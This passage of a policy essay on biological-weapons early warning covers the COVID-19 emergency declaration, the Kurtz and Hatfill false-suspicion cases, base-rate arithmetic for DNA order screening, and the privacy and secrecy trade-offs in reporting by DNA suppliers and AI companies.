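The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the world's reaction to COVID-19 for the WHO's members. Its report, *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the WHO could have declared an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. The report also called February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. By then every health minister had heard the warning, so another reporting channel would have made little difference.

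Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the pandemic as a stress test of biological monitoring. As a test of weapons warning it has an obvious limit. Hospitals can report only an illness that has already begun, and by that stage any chance to warn of the program behind it has gone. (The United States also left the WHO in January 2026, which makes its links with other health authorities more dependent on direct arrangements.)

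Today's channels work best when the first person to see a sign can act on it. A DNA supplier can refuse an order before the government has read its report, and the FBI can then investigate the customer. An AI developer can close an account or delay a model. It is much less clear who would act on weak signs about a foreign government when they are held by several companies and agencies in different countries. That decision would end up with a president or prime minister, who would want to know how reliable each sign was. Colin Powell should have been given that information about Curveball.

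### The cost of suspecting the wrong person

In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. Police noticed the laboratory equipment he used in his art and told the FBI. His bacteria were harmless and his wife had died naturally, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. That year the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million with Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the army's medical institute. Officials had publicly connected Hatfill, who was innocent, with the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

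The police officers in Buffalo reasonably reported a sign that fitted an indicator list quite well. The harm came from what officials did after learning that the explanation was innocent.

False suspicion will be common because hostile customers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten customers in a million want to make a weapon, and that a screening system flags nine of them and one in every 1,000 of the others. Of the roughly 1,009 people flagged, slightly under 1 per cent are hostile. If the company can clear 95 per cent of the innocent ones by phoning them or their employers, about 50 innocent customers remain. The nine hostile customers then make up about 15 per cent of those still flagged, provided none of them deceives the company into clearing them.

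The order of the steps therefore matters a great deal. Under the new American policy, according to NTI, screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they could not resolve. The screening services' reports give earlier notice but will name more innocent people, since suppliers report only after someone who knows the customer has had a chance to ask about the order. Using both is sensible if officials wait for the supplier's answer before acting on a flag, but unfair if the flag stays in a scientist's file after the supplier has cleared the order.

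Conversations with AI models raise a harder privacy question than DNA orders because they may contain medical worries, unpublished ideas or idle curiosity, while an order shows that somebody wants a particular product. Researchers who expect a company to pass their questions to the police may stop asking them or move to a service that keeps no records. Safeguards already block some harmless biology questions, but a visit from the FBI would harm an innocent researcher much more than a refused question does.

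Parts of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill reflect some concern for privacy. Its biological section refers to anonymised data, and another section would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on Americans. Anonymous data is useful for studying outbreaks and trends, but less useful for stopping a particular person, because someone eventually has to identify that person.

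Companies have their own secrets to protect. Pfizer's anger over visits by Russian experts helped turn Washington against treaty inspections in 2001. Today, OpenAI has the right to redact its assessors' reports, and California keeps incident reports out of public records. These compromises between disclosure and secrecy probably make companies more willing to report, but they also mean that outsiders must trust an official or assessor who has seen the evidence, as readers of the public case against the Soviet Union had to in the 1980s. Teran adds that when companies keep their best biological tools private, misuse may become harder, but outsiders also know less about what the tools can do.

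Earlier notice is easiest to justify when the first response causes little trouble, stays private and can be reversed. A phone call from a supplier takes a few minutes of an honest scientist's time, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. Searches and public accusations need stronger evidence because they can ruin a career, and accusing a state can help to start a war.
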